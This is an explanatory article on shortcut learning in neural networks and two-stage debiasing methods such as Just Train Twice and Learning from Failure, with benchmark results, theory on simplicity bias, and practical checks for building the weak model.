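# Training a network on what a weak model gets wrong, to reduce reliance on shortcuts

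## Shortcuts, groups and the two-stage idea

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not do so reliably in other conditions. A neural network that has learned a shortcut scores well on data like its training data and badly where the shortcut no longer holds. One family of remedies uses two models. Researchers first train a weak model, limited so that it learns mainly shortcuts. They then train the main model, which they intend to use, with less emphasis on the examples that the weak model already predicts well. Researchers also call the weak model the low-capacity, biased or identification model, and the main model the high-capacity, debiased or final model.

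### Waterbirds on land

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset, which isolates the problem. They cut birds out of photographs in one public collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. They labelled gulls, pelicans, mallards and other birds of sea and lake "waterbird", and all other birds "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds against a forest.

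The bird is the core feature, meaning a feature that bears on the label in every condition of interest (some papers say "invariant feature"), and the background is the shortcut. An example is aligned if the shortcut points to the correct label, as with a landbird in a forest, and conflicting if it points to the wrong one, as with a mallard in a bamboo forest. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a shortcut value, so Waterbirds has four groups. The table gives each group's training count, from *ExMap* (2024), and its test accuracy after ordinary training, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues measured in *Just Train Twice* (2021).

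| Group | Type | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | aligned | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | aligned | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | conflicting | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | conflicting | 56 | 72.6% |

The average of these accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training set, is 97.3%, even though the network mislabels more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land. The average stays high because conflicting examples are rare in the training set. A classifier that sorted the training pictures by background alone would be right on 4,555 of 4,795, or 95%, and wrong on every conflicting example.

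Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that sum. The usual measure of the damage is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network by ERM until it classified every training image correctly, including those 56. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, so its weakness appeared only on new images. Liu and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% because they chose their training settings to improve that measure.

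In-distribution test data come from the same source as the training data, in the same proportions, while out-of-distribution test data differ in source or proportions. Average accuracy is normally measured in-distribution. Worst-group accuracy shows how low accuracy could go if the mix of groups changed. Measuring it takes enough conflicting examples, so Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in their validation and test sets. They warn that tuning would be noisier in a real project, where the validation set would normally come from the skewed training data.

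### The other datasets

Researchers still use Waterbirds as a benchmark, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). Five other benchmarks appear repeatedly in this literature.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is whether the hair is blond, and the shortcut is gender, since most blond people in the data are women. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

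MultiNLI tests natural language inference, in which a model must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often produced contradictions by adding a negation, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became a shortcut to the label "contradiction". The three labels, with and without negation, make six groups. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Liu and colleagues found that ERM was less accurate on neutral pairs with negation (67.9%) than on this smallest group (80.4%).

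CivilComments is a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Mentions of certain demographic identities are correlated with toxicity in the training data. The standard evaluation crosses eight identities with the two labels to give 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. ERM scored 92.6% on average and 57.4% on the worst group. In the breakdown by Liu and colleagues, the errors fall mostly on toxic comments, the rarer label, rather than on non-toxic comments that mention an identity, where a shortcut might be expected to cause them. The worst group is toxic comments that mention Christians. Balancing the two labels did about as well on this dataset as group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the worst group and needs group labels. Some of the low worst-group accuracy therefore probably reflects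 a shortage of toxic examples more than a shortcut.

Colored MNIST adds colour that correlates with the label to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Versions differ in their labels and in how closely the colour follows them. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) used a version in which a deep network scored 99.9% on coloured test digits and 38.4% on ordinary ones.

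HANS is used only to test models, which are trained on MultiNLI. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that such models label a pair "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. That rule is right when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but wrong when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". Training on MultiNLI does little to correct the rule, because 2,158 training pairs fit it and only 261 break it. To test this rule and two narrower versions of it, the researchers generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, and the rule gives the wrong label for half of them. All four models they tried did well on the MultiNLI test set, but their accuracy was mostly under 10% on the pairs where the rule fails, when guessing would have given 50%. BERT, a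 pretrained language model that was then among the best at the task, got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

### Why the easy feature comes first

The waterbird's shape was always available to the network. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues use the term simplicity bias for the tendency of models to use simple features rather than complex ones when either would fit the training data. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites several earlier findings that networks learn simple functions before complex ones.

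*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that shows how strong the preference can be. The researchers made each image by stacking two small pictures. In the first class a handwritten 0 sat above a car, and in the second a handwritten 1 sat above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four common image networks reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, the networks' outputs lost all relation to the label, but shuffling the vehicles instead changed nothing. One of these networks scored 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were learnable.

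In a second experiment, the easy feature was less accurate than the harder ones. Shah and colleagues made artificial data in which a single straight cut on one coordinate separated the classes correctly only 95% of the time. Each of the other informative coordinates separated them perfectly but needed a boundary with six pieces. Networks trained on all the coordinates used only the noisy one and reached about 95% test accuracy. With that coordinate removed, the same networks reached 100%.

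These datasets are constructed. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers use such datasets because features are easy to define in them, while there is no general definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real shortcuts are also simple, and results on Waterbirds give this some support. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM early, the network already had 93.8% average accuracy but only 6.7% on its worst group, close to what a classifier using only the background would score. Worst-group accuracy rose to 60.0% with longer training.

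The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. A candidate predictor $p$ then costs

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, $N$ the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. With few examples the first term dominates and the simple predictor wins. If the core feature is more complex but predicts better, it takes over once

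$$N > \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{core}}}$$

A nearly perfect shortcut makes the denominator small, so the network needs a lot of data before using the core feature becomes worthwhile. On a version of Colored MNIST where the label is whether the digit is above or below 5, the predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with those of trained networks.

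Marty and colleagues also built the opposite case, in which the unreliable feature was harder to learn than the digit. This feature was a watermark from a large bank of patterns, and it predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. Simplicity bias kept networks relying on the digit at moderate amounts of data, but they moved to the watermark as the data grew. A weak model would not help against such a watermark, because it would learn the digit first, and training the main model on the examples the weak model got wrong would push it towards the watermark.

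### The two-stage recipe

For shortcuts that are easy to learn, the procedure has five steps:

1. Check the data for signs of a shortcut, and for at least some conflicting examples.
2. Train a weak model on the ordinary labels. It may be a very small network, or a normal one stopped early.
3. Run the weak model over the training set and turn its predictions into a weight for each example, low where it is right and confident, high where it is wrong. Some methods pass on its predictions themselves, so that the main model learns only the residual, the part the weak model leaves unexplained.
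4. Train the main model with these weights or residuals, and tune its settings.
5. Test the main model on conflicting examples as well as on average, and put it to use without the weak model.

In the ideal case, the weak model sorts the Waterbirds images purely by background, so its error set, the training examples it misclassifies, is exactly the 240 conflicting images. With a weight of 19 each, the 56 waterbirds on land count as 1,064 images, close to the 1,057 waterbirds on water, and the 184 landbirds on water count as 3,496, close to the 3,498 on land. The two backgrounds then have nearly equal weight within each label, so the background carries practically no information about the label, and the main model can lower its loss only by using the bird.

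The approach assumes that what a weak model can learn well is likely to be a shortcut. This assumption fails when the simple feature is the best predictor available, which *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) acknowledges is true of some datasets, as a limitation of its own related method. Downweighting the examples that feature explains would then discard good evidence. The approach also cannot work if the training set contains no examples where the shortcut and the intended feature conflict. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that when two features are perfectly correlated in the training data, no training method can determine which one is intended without outside information.

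Dagaev and colleagues call this assumption the "too-good-to-be-true prior". It limits Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Machine learning researchers have long guarded against solutions that are too complex, and Dagaev and colleagues want them to be equally suspicious of solutions that are too simple. Their example is a horse detector that relies on green grass. It works in Spain, where its training pictures come from, but fails in snow-covered Siberia. Evolution needed millions of years and billions of neurons to produce brains that recognise objects, and engineers have worked on the problem for decades, so they think it unlikely that a trivial solution was available all along.

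The argument depends on the premise that the task is hard. It is persuasive for recognising animals in photographs but has little force for sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones, where colour is both the easy feature and the right one. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be certain in advance which features are shortcuts. Even if all shortcuts are simple, as they claim, some simple features may not be shortcuts, so the prior is an assumption that may be wrong for a particular dataset. In their experiments on small photographs with artificial shortcuts added, acting on this prior reduced the main model's reliance on the shortcut.

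### From known biases to unknown ones

The idea developed in work on language, where researchers had already catalogued biases such as word overlap. According to Dagaev and colleagues' survey of earlier work, two 2019 methods, DRiFt and the one in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, treated simple solutions as shortcuts but required someone to identify the shortcut first. Several groups dropped that requirement in 2020, including Utama and colleagues for language and Nam and colleagues for images. Nam and colleagues' method, Learning from Failure, trains both models side by side and deliberately exaggerates the weak model's preference for easy examples. In 2021, *Just Train Twice* reduced the procedure to training an ordinary network, stopping early, listing its mistakes, and training again with those mistakes counting more. On four datasets, it closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group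 accuracy between ERM and group DRO. The method needed no group labels for the training examples, but Liu and colleagues, who developed it, still used them on a smaller validation set to choose the settings.

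## Checking whether the data suit the method

Training the main model on a weak model's mistakes helps only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, the training set contains some examples where the two conflict, and the core feature is too hard for the weak model. A practitioner can check all three conditions, at least roughly, before training the main model. Checking the training data cannot establish that the easy feature is a shortcut, so the practitioner has to judge that from knowledge of the task.

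### Is the shortcut easier to learn?

A misleading correlation in the training data does not always harm a network. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning from Failure* by swapping the label and the shortcut. In their version of Colored MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour in 99% of the training images. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the colour, then tested both on images in which every digit appeared equally often in every colour. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on data where digit and colour were unrelated. They repeated the experiment on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which each kind of object usually has its own type of image damage, such as fog or pixelation.

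| Dataset | Label | Possible shortcut | Accuracy, trained without the correlation | Accuracy, trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 96.4% | 50.3% |
| Colored MNIST | colour | digit | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | corruption | 80.0% | 22.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | corruption | object | 99.6% | 98.3% |

Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if training on the biased data lowers accuracy on balanced test data, and benign if it does not. Colour is a malignant bias for a network learning digits, while digit shape is a benign bias for a network learning colours. The correlation is equally strong in both cases, but colour is easier to learn than digit shape. If the bias is benign, a second stage is unnecessary.

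Malignant and benign biases also produce different training curves. Under a malignant bias, the loss on aligned examples quickly drops to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rises at first and starts to fall only once the aligned loss is close to zero. Under a benign bias, the two curves are almost indistinguishable. To plot them, a practitioner has to know which examples conflict with the suspected shortcut, which means labeling the shortcut on at least a sample of the training set.

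How much easier the shortcut has to be depends on how often it is right. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which a network learns the shortcut faster than the core feature early in training:

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

Here $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of training examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. When the shortcut agrees only half the time, the left side is zero and the condition fails. When it agrees 95% of the time, as in Waterbirds, the shortcut has to be about 11% stronger than the core feature for the condition to hold. The proof covers a simplified model of training and leaves the strengths unknown, so nobody can apply the formula to a real photo collection.

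In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a related result for an ordinary two-layer network. The label depends on whether two input bits differ, which no linear rule can compute, and a third bit is the shortcut. As the input grows and the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero, the trained network's accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones. This happens even with about enough data for the network to learn the two-bit rule if there were no shortcut. They point out that Just Train Twice relies on networks learning shortcuts faster than core features, an assumption that had lacked theoretical justification.

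Networks do not always learn the shortcut before the core feature. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built artificial datasets in which they could set the complexity of both features. In some of these, each feature was a "staircase", a function made of terms of increasing complexity, where learning the simple terms helps with the harder ones. Networks trained on these datasets learned both features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues also constructed a case in which methods that rely on early shortcut learning fail completely. They argue that staircases resemble real data more closely than functions that a network learns all at once. If so, a network stopped early may already have learned part of the core feature, and its errors will be a poor guide to which examples have conflicting features.

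### Are there enough conflicting examples?

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, measured the effect of having too few examples that conflict with a shortcut. They created a shortcut of known reliability by adding a digit to the start of each hypothesis in 20,000 MultiNLI training examples: 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. This "cheating feature" matched the correct label with probability $p$ and one of the two wrong labels otherwise. The weak model was a language model with 4 million parameters, and the main model was BERT with 110 million. They tested both on sentence pairs where the digit carried no useful information.

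At $p = 0.9$ the weak model's test accuracy had fallen to 0%, so it was following the digit. Sanh and colleagues describe the test digits as random, but a model following evenly distributed random digits would score about 33%, so the 0% suggests that the test digits always pointed to a wrong label. From $p = 0.6$ upwards, BERT trained to correct the weak model lost accuracy more slowly than BERT trained in the ordinary way, but its accuracy also dropped as $p$ approached 1.

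The main model learns mostly from the conflicting examples, of which there are only about $20{,}000 \times (1-p)$. That leaves 2,000 examples at $p = 0.9$, 200 at $p = 0.99$ and 20 at $p = 0.999$. Sanh and colleagues call this a "few-shot regime". The main model may have stopped relying on the shortcut, but it has too few examples to learn the task.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, ran an earlier version of this experiment that separates these two causes of failure. They used SNLI, a similar dataset with 549,367 training pairs, and wrote the name of a label at the start of the hypothesis. With a cheating rate of 0.9, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy, while models trained with their method lost at most about 5 at any rate they plotted. They also tried an ideal case in which they knew the shortcut exactly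 and deleted every example it explained. Accuracy still fell at high cheating rates, which they attribute to having too few examples left. At a rate of exactly 1, the weak model is right about everything, the main model receives no training signal, and all the models can only guess on the test set. He et al. conclude that one then has to collect more data or construct new examples.

The method's benefit can grow at first as conflicting examples become rarer, because ordinary training gets worse, and then shrink. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, Nam and colleagues' method raised accuracy on balanced test data by 14.7 points when 95% of the 50,000 training images were aligned and by 19.2 points at 98%. The gain fell to 13.7 points at 99.5%, where only 250 conflicting images remained. On Colored MNIST the gain was still growing at 99.5%, so no single minimum number of conflicting examples applies to every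 dataset. The minimum depends on how much the main model needs to learn from them.

Without labels for the shortcut, one can look for conflicting examples among the weak model's most confident errors. Sanh and colleagues read 1,000 such errors from MultiNLI. In 43% of them, the weak model had predicted "contradiction" for a hypothesis that contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted "entailment" for two sentences with at least five words in common. Both patterns match known shortcuts. They also found a less familiar one, in which words such as "dull" and "boring" often led the model to predict "contradiction". If confident errors are very rare, or have nothing in common except wrong labels, the main model has little to learn from them.

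### Is the core feature beyond the weak model?

A weak model that does almost as well as a strong one may be relying on a shortcut, and Dagaev and colleagues propose using a small gap between the two as an early warning. For MNIST, their weak model was softmax regression, a linear classifier applied directly to the pixels, and their strong model was a 56-layer network. They ran the same comparison on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, using a weak model with a single convolutional layer. In the stylised version of Tiny ImageNet, each class has its own artistic texture, which serves as the shortcut. In the table, the training and test images are of the same kind.

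| Dataset | Weak model | Strong model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 90.8% | 99.6% | 8.8 |
| MNIST, coloured | 97.0% | 99.9% | 2.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, plain | 8.5% | 41.4% | 32.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, stylised | 70.1% | 88.0% | 17.9 |

The gap narrows in both cases when the shortcut is present, but a narrow gap can also mean that the task is easy. A linear classifier gets 90.8% on plain digits without colour, so a score of 97.0% would not look suspicious to someone who had never seen the plain version, and in a real project there is usually no plain version to compare with. The Tiny ImageNet result is more convincing because few people would expect one convolutional layer to sort photographs into 200 classes with 70% accuracy. The reliability of the warning therefore depends on how accurately one can estimate beforehand how well such a simple model should do.

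Testing the weak model on examples without the shortcut is more informative. After training on stylised photographs, Dagaev and colleagues' weak model scored 0.7% on plain ones, where guessing would give 0.5%, so it had learned almost nothing except texture. After training on coloured digits, the linear classifier still scored 61.7% on plain digits, so it had evidently learned something about the core feature, their shapes.

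Another way to rule out an easy task is to withhold information that any valid solution would need. He and colleagues trained a classifier on only the hypothesis, although nobody can tell whether one sentence follows from another without reading both. It scored 61.8% on SNLI, compared with 34.2% for always choosing the most common label, which is good evidence of a shortcut. A different classifier, which used both sentences but ignored word order, scored 81.2%. He and colleagues caution that part of this score is legitimate, since the words in a sentence carry a lot of information about its possible meanings.

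Mistaking legitimate knowledge for a shortcut can lower the main model's accuracy. BERT scored 90.8% on SNLI after ordinary training and 89.8% when He and colleagues trained it to correct the hypothesis-only classifier. When they used the classifier that ignored word order, it scored 84.7%. Some loss on ordinary test data is expected even when the method works, but the larger drop fits their explanation that the main model discarded useful information. In an extreme case, Sanh and colleagues used a weak model with 41 million parameters, and the main model's accuracy on MultiNLI fell to 28%, below chance. Dagaev and colleagues also found smaller benefits on pairs of classes that were easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, possibly because the weak model could learn what the objects themselves look like.

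### Why the training data cannot settle the question

He and colleagues define a biased feature by comparing two distributions. If $b(x)$ is the biased part of an input $x$, and $y$ is the label, then

$$p(y \mid b(x)) \neq q(y \mid b(x))$$

where $p$ describes the training data and $q$ the data the model will meet later. The training set contains information only about $p$. He and colleagues therefore state that good performance on $q$ is impossible without additional information.

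Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, make the problem concrete with two binary features and a binary label. The data come from two environments, meaning sets of conditions under which the shortcut is reliable to different degrees, mixed in equal parts. Two different worlds could have produced them:

- In one world, the first feature is the core feature and agrees with the label 75% of the time. The second is a shortcut that agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
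- In the other world, the second feature is the core feature and agrees with the label 85% of the time. The first is a shortcut that agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

After mixing, the first feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and the second 85% of the time in both worlds. Each combination of features and label is also as common in one world as in the other. For instance, both features are right in 63.75% of examples, because $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$. More data would therefore not help tell the two worlds apart. Lin and colleagues prove that, for data of the kind they study, there is always another process with different core features that would produce the same distribution.

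They then built both worlds from coloured digits. The first feature was the digit's shape and the second its colour, and in the test data the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. They compared ordinary training, Nam and colleagues' method, and two methods that look for features whose relation to the label is stable across environments. IRM requires environment labels, while EIIL infers the environments from an ordinary network's predictions.

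| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM did well in both worlds. EIIL succeeded when colour was the shortcut and failed when colour was the core feature, because it treated shape as the core feature in both. Learning from Failure improved on ERM by less than 7 points in the first world, perhaps because a quarter of the labels disagree with the digit's shape and so act as noise. In the second world, where the easy feature was valid, it lost 6 points.

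Environment labels are useful only if the shortcut behaves differently across environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows for a linear model that without such differences, the core features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. A few very different environments can help more than many similar ones. Pooling data from different environments can also hide the differences needed to tell the shortcut from the core feature. In an example from *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023), the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature in one environment and noisier in the other, and the two features predict the label equally well once the data are pooled.

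Two-stage methods get around the impossibility by assuming that easy features are shortcuts. Nam and colleagues describe this as a yes-or-no kind of human knowledge, which takes much less work to provide than a label for every example. Someone still has to supply it. For example, a radiologist might know that a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray has no bearing on the diagnosis, but no one could establish that from the X-rays and their labels alone.

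### A short checklist

1. Name the suspected shortcut and a realistic situation in which it would stop predicting the label. If there is no such situation, treat the feature as valid and train normally.
2. Label the suspected shortcut on a sample of the training data, and count the conflicting examples in each class. If there are none, collect or construct some before going further.
3. Train an ordinary network and plot the loss for aligned and conflicting examples separately. If the curves coincide, the bias is probably benign.
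4. Test the weak model on examples where the shortcut is absent. If it does much better than chance, it has learned part of the core feature and is too strong.
5. Read the weak model's most confident errors. Continue if many of them conflict with the suspected shortcut, and stop if most are simply mislabelled.

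## Building the weak model

The weak model should be confidently right on aligned examples and confidently wrong on conflicting ones. If it also fails on aligned examples, its errors are little help in identifying the shortcut. If it succeeds on conflicting examples, it has learned part of the core feature. Researchers have limited weak models by making the network small, stopping its training early, giving it little data, hiding part of the input, or using a loss that favours easy examples.

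### A small network

For MultiNLI, Sanh and colleagues used a weak model with two layers and 4 million parameters, roughly 4% of the size of BERT. They trained both models on the same data. The weak model reached 67% accuracy on MultiNLI, compared with 84% for BERT after ordinary training.

A small network takes little compute to train, and nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance. If the network is too small to represent the core feature, the length of training also matters less. It is hard to choose the right size, since a network that is weak on one task may be able to solve another.

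### Stopping early

Just Train Twice uses the same architecture for both models and limits the weak one by capping its number of epochs, or passes through the training data. If the weak model trained for too many epochs, it could fit every training example and leave the error set empty. Liu and colleagues varied the weak model's training on Waterbirds between 20 and 100 epochs. The main model's worst-group accuracy was high when the weak model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and dropped on either side of that range.

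*Echoes* (2023) tracked weak models' error rates on each group of training examples over 30 epochs and found problems with training for too long or too briefly. As training continued, the models fitted the conflicting examples as well, so their errors no longer separated these from the aligned ones. Early in training, the models had not fully learned the shortcut and still made some errors on aligned examples. Aligned examples are so numerous that even a low error rate on them adds many to the error set. In Waterbirds, a 5% error rate on the 4,555 aligned images would add 228 images, almost as many as the 240 conflicting images in the whole training set.

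Liu and colleagues chose the number of epochs using group labels on a validation set. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes stopping at a target training accuracy instead, which needs no group labels. In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, the correlation between the network's errors and the examples that truly conflicted with the shortcut was about 0.6 once training accuracy reached 75%. That target would not work for Waterbirds, where a model that labelled every picture "landbird" would score 77%. A practitioner therefore has to set the target based on the class balance and the suspected strength of the shortcut.

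Early stopping also fails if the network learns both features together, as in the staircase datasets of Qiu and colleagues.

### A small training sample

A large network can serve as the weak model if it is trained on very little data. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained a full-size copy of BERT on 2,000 of MultiNLI's 392,000 training pairs. Marty and colleagues' later theory supports this choice, since it predicts that learning favors simple predictors when data are scarce.

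Utama and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial shortcut. They added a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of the MultiNLI examples, and in 60% to 90% of those, the digit indicated the correct label. Within 10,000 training steps, BERT scored 100% on test pairs where the digit indicated the correct label and almost 0% on pairs where it indicated a wrong one.

A network stopped that early makes a poor weak model because its predictions are not confident enough. After one pass through 5,000 examples, it gave most of its predictions a probability of about 0.4, close to the 0.33 that an even split among three labels would give. Three passes through 2,000 examples produced confident predictions. Confidence matters because the second stage uses the weak model's probabilities to decide how much each example counts.

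To choose the settings, Utama and colleagues tried every combination of 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 examples with one to five epochs. They looked for a weak model that met two conditions:

- Its accuracy on training examples it had not seen was about 60% to 70%.
- It gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9.

Both conditions can be checked without group labels. For MultiNLI, the search led to 2,000 examples and three epochs. For an easier task, deciding whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing, it led to 500 examples and four epochs. The accuracy range is a rule of thumb, and 65% is much closer to guessing with two labels than with three.

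A sample of 2,000 could by chance contain too few aligned examples, so Utama and colleagues repeated the MultiNLI training with ten random seeds. In nine runs, overall accuracy stayed between 61% and 65%. These models scored 79% to 85% on pairs that a simple word-overlap classifier got right and 56% to 59% on the others. The other run did no better than guessing, a failure that is easy to notice and to fix by drawing another sample. Guessing would give about 33%, so the scores of 56% to 59% show that the weak models had learned something besides word overlap, which may have been other shortcuts, part of the real task, or both.

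The sample size of 2,000 applies to BERT on this task. A network with stronger pretrained features might learn the core feature from that many examples, so each new network needs its own search.

### Restricted input

Hiding information the task requires, such as the premise, limits even a powerful network. But this method requires a rough idea of where the shortcut lies.

He and colleagues compared their hypothesis-only classifier and the one that ignored word order with a third weak model. This third model used hand-chosen features, including which words the sentences shared, whether the hypothesis contained a negation, and how much the sentences differed in length. The researchers then trained BERT to correct each weak model and tested BERT on HANS.

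The table shows F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, for the HANS pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. In the three types of pair, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order, as an unbroken sequence, or as a complete grammatical unit.

| Weak model's input | Weak model's accuracy on MultiNLI | Any order | Unbroken sequence | Grammatical unit |
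|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weak model (ERM) | – | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 52.5% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Both sentences, no word order | 66.1% | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Hand-chosen features | 65.4% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

The hand-chosen features gave the best result on two of the three types, and on all three when He and colleagues used either of two other networks as the main model. They attribute this to how closely the features match the shortcut that HANS tests. The weak model using these features scored 0 on all three types, so it was relying entirely on word overlap.

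That explanation does not account for the hypothesis-only classifier. It was not given the premise, so it could not measure overlap, yet training against it raised BERT's score on the first type from 7.8 to 79.8. A weak model can evidently help with a shortcut it has not learned, although how it does so is unclear from this result.

### A loss that favours easy examples

Instead of limiting the network, one can change what it learns from. Nam and colleagues trained their weak model with generalised cross-entropy, a loss introduced by Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the loss is

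$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p$. Differentiating with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$ shows how the two losses are related:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{1-p^q}{q}\right) = -p^{q-1}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta} = p^q\left(-\frac{1}{p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}\right) = p^q\,\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial\theta}$$

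The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$, so an example gets less weight when the network gives its correct label a low probability $p$. The next table shows this for $q = 0.7$. "Gradient size" is the size of the gradient with respect to the network's raw score for the correct label. For cross-entropy, this is $1-p$.

| $p$ | Gradient size, cross-entropy | Multiplier $p^{0.7}$ | Gradient size, generalised cross-entropy |
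|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.093 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.180 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.039 |

Under cross-entropy, the example at $p = 0.1$ has nine times the influence of the one at $p = 0.9$. Generalised cross-entropy reduces this ratio to about two. An example at $p = 0.01$ has even less influence than the one at $p = 0.9$. The effect reinforces itself because the network learns aligned examples first, which raises their multipliers, while the conflicting examples it keeps getting wrong do little to correct it.

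Nam and colleagues tested how much this loss contributes by replacing it with ordinary cross-entropy in the weak model and leaving the rest of their method unchanged. In both training sets, 99% of the examples were aligned. The figures are accuracies on balanced test data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Their method, cross-entropy | Their method, generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 50.3% | 49.9% | 74.0% |
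| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 22.7% | 25.2% | 41.4% |

Almost all the benefit disappeared without generalised cross-entropy. On Colored MNIST, a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy got about half of the conflicting examples right, while the weak model trained with generalised cross-entropy did little better than guessing on them. The loss probably matters so much because Nam and colleagues train the weak model alongside the main one until the end. Just Train Twice stops its weak model early and works with ordinary cross-entropy.

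Raising $q$ strengthens the preference for easy examples but makes learning harder. At $q = 1$ the loss is equivalent to mean absolute error. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network with that loss on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and its accuracy peaked at 38.3% in 2,000 epochs. With cross-entropy, the network reached 39.9% after seven epochs. They recommend a $q$ between 0 and 1.

Zhang and Sabuncu designed the loss to stop networks from fitting wrong labels. This is a problem when the loss is used to train a weak model, because the weak model will tend to get mislabelled examples wrong along with conflicting ones, and the main model will then concentrate on both.

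### Memorised examples

A large network can learn the correct label of a conflicting example by memorising it, without learning the core feature. *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (2021) identifies this as a weakness of scoring training examples by the weak model's own probabilities, because a network that has memorised every training example gives conflicting examples the same low scores as aligned ones.

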